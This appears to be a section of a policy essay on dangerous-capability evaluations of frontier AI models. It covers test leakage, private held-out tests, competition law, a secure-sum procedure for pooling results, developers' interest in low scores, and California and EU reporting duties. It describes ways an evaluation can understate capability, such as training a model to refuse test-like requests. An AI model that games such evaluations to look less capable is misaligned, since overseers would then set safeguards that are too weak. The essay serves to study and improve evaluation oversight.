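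Leaked test material can distort a test of dangerous capabilities in either direction. If the model has memorized solutions, it looks more capable than it is. If the developer has trained it to refuse requests that look like the test, it may look less capable, even though a slightly different request would still work. The second error is more dangerous because it could lead to the release of a model with safeguards that are too weak.

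Outsiders can rarely tell whether test material has leaked into a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped when METR left out the public tasks, but this doesn't prove a leak, since removing any group of tasks can change the estimate. Nobody outside Anthropic can search its training data to find out.

Held-out tests are the standard remedy, and evaluators already use them widely. About 85% of the tasks in METR's set were not publicly available. Evaluators can also use private tasks to check for a leak. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks and 60 of 100 private ones of the same difficulty. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 percentage points, so a 20-point difference is strong evidence of something other than luck. With only 20 tasks of each kind, chance would typically produce a difference of about 14 points, so a 20-point difference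 would be much weaker evidence.

Private tests have two drawbacks. First, they gradually lose their secrecy as evaluators use them. Evaluators who test a model through the developer's service send their questions to the developer's computers and have to trust the developer not to keep them. Running the test on protected hardware would help. Second, other people can't check a private test for mistakes. In the institutes' joint exercise, reviewers who could read the tasks found that one named the wrong file. If the test had been secret, readers would have seen the failures but not the mistake in the task.

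Developers' own private tests raise a further difficulty. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey. Keeping test questions secret can keep them out of other companies' training data, but the company whose model is being judged still has them. Keeping them from that company requires someone independent to write and hold them.

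### Competition law

AI developers have reason to consult a lawyer before sharing results with each other, unlike the Polymath8 mathematicians, who weren't selling anything. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or agreeing to limit what they sell. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be illegal if it makes such coordination easier.

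How much this matters depends on what the developers want to do. Telling a competitor that a model completed six steps of a simulated attack carries little risk, but sharing training costs or planned release dates carries more. A promise not to release any model above a certain level could look like an agreement to limit output, even if everyone involved was worried about safety. Pachocki's proposal for shared limits based on perplexity would therefore need legal advice, while a table of test results could probably avoid most of the problem.

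The law evidently allows some cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic shared conclusions about safety, but not business plans, when they tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, and again when they coordinated their statement on cryptography in December 2026.

Developers could also share results through an independent evaluator. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could compare companies that don't exchange data directly. Competitors can still break the law by passing sensitive information through a third party, so they would need written rules about what the evaluator may pass on.

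Developers can calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three companies want to know how many of their unreleased models, in total, have completed all ten steps of the break-in. Company A has one such model, B has none and C has two.

1. A picks a secret random number, say 583, adds its own 1 and sends 584 to B.
2. B adds 0 and sends 584 to C.
3. C adds 2 and sends 586 back to A.
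4. A subtracts 583 and announces the total, 3.

B and C have seen only numbers that look random to them. A knows that B and C have two such models in total, but not how many each has. The procedure protects the companies' privacy unless A and C secretly compare notes, but it doesn't stop a company from entering a false number.

### A developer's interest in a low reading

Everyone in the prime-gap work wanted the lowest possible bound on H_1. This caused little trouble, because a bound counted only if its proof held up when checked. An AI developer may also want a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, since a high one can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. But the developer runs most of the tests, and outsiders often can't check them.

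Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a small choice of wording can matter. The public version said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had access to. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

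No available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate in November was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. "About 2, and possibly more" would therefore have informed readers better than "not yet 2", though both fit the central estimate. The difference mattered in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

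This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It had given METR the private version, and METR was free to publish its disagreement. But a reader who had only the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2.

METR had found a different weakness in Anthropic's February report, arguing that the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. METR (2026) also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A company's interest in a low reading can affect which evidence it collects and when it decides it has enough, even if it doesn't hide a high score.

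Companies sometimes have the opposite interest. OpenAI had good reason to publicize the record of 186, because a mathematical record is good advertising for a model. A company can want the same model to score high in mathematics and low in cyberattacks, and outsiders should be more cautious about results that the company would like to be true.

Legal duties to report are the main proposed remedy, since a company can't drop them when they become inconvenient. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers releasing a new frontier model must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. For models they use only internally, they must send summaries of such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers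 of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

These duties cover less than a shared capability table would need. A developer can meet the Californian requirement with a summary, and a high score in a private test is not by itself an incident that it must report within days. The laws also don't specify how hard a developer must try to make its model show a dangerous ability, so a company that tests less thoroughly may have less to disclose.

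The Californian law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. If a model later causes serious harm, investigators could compare what the developer published with what it knew at the time.
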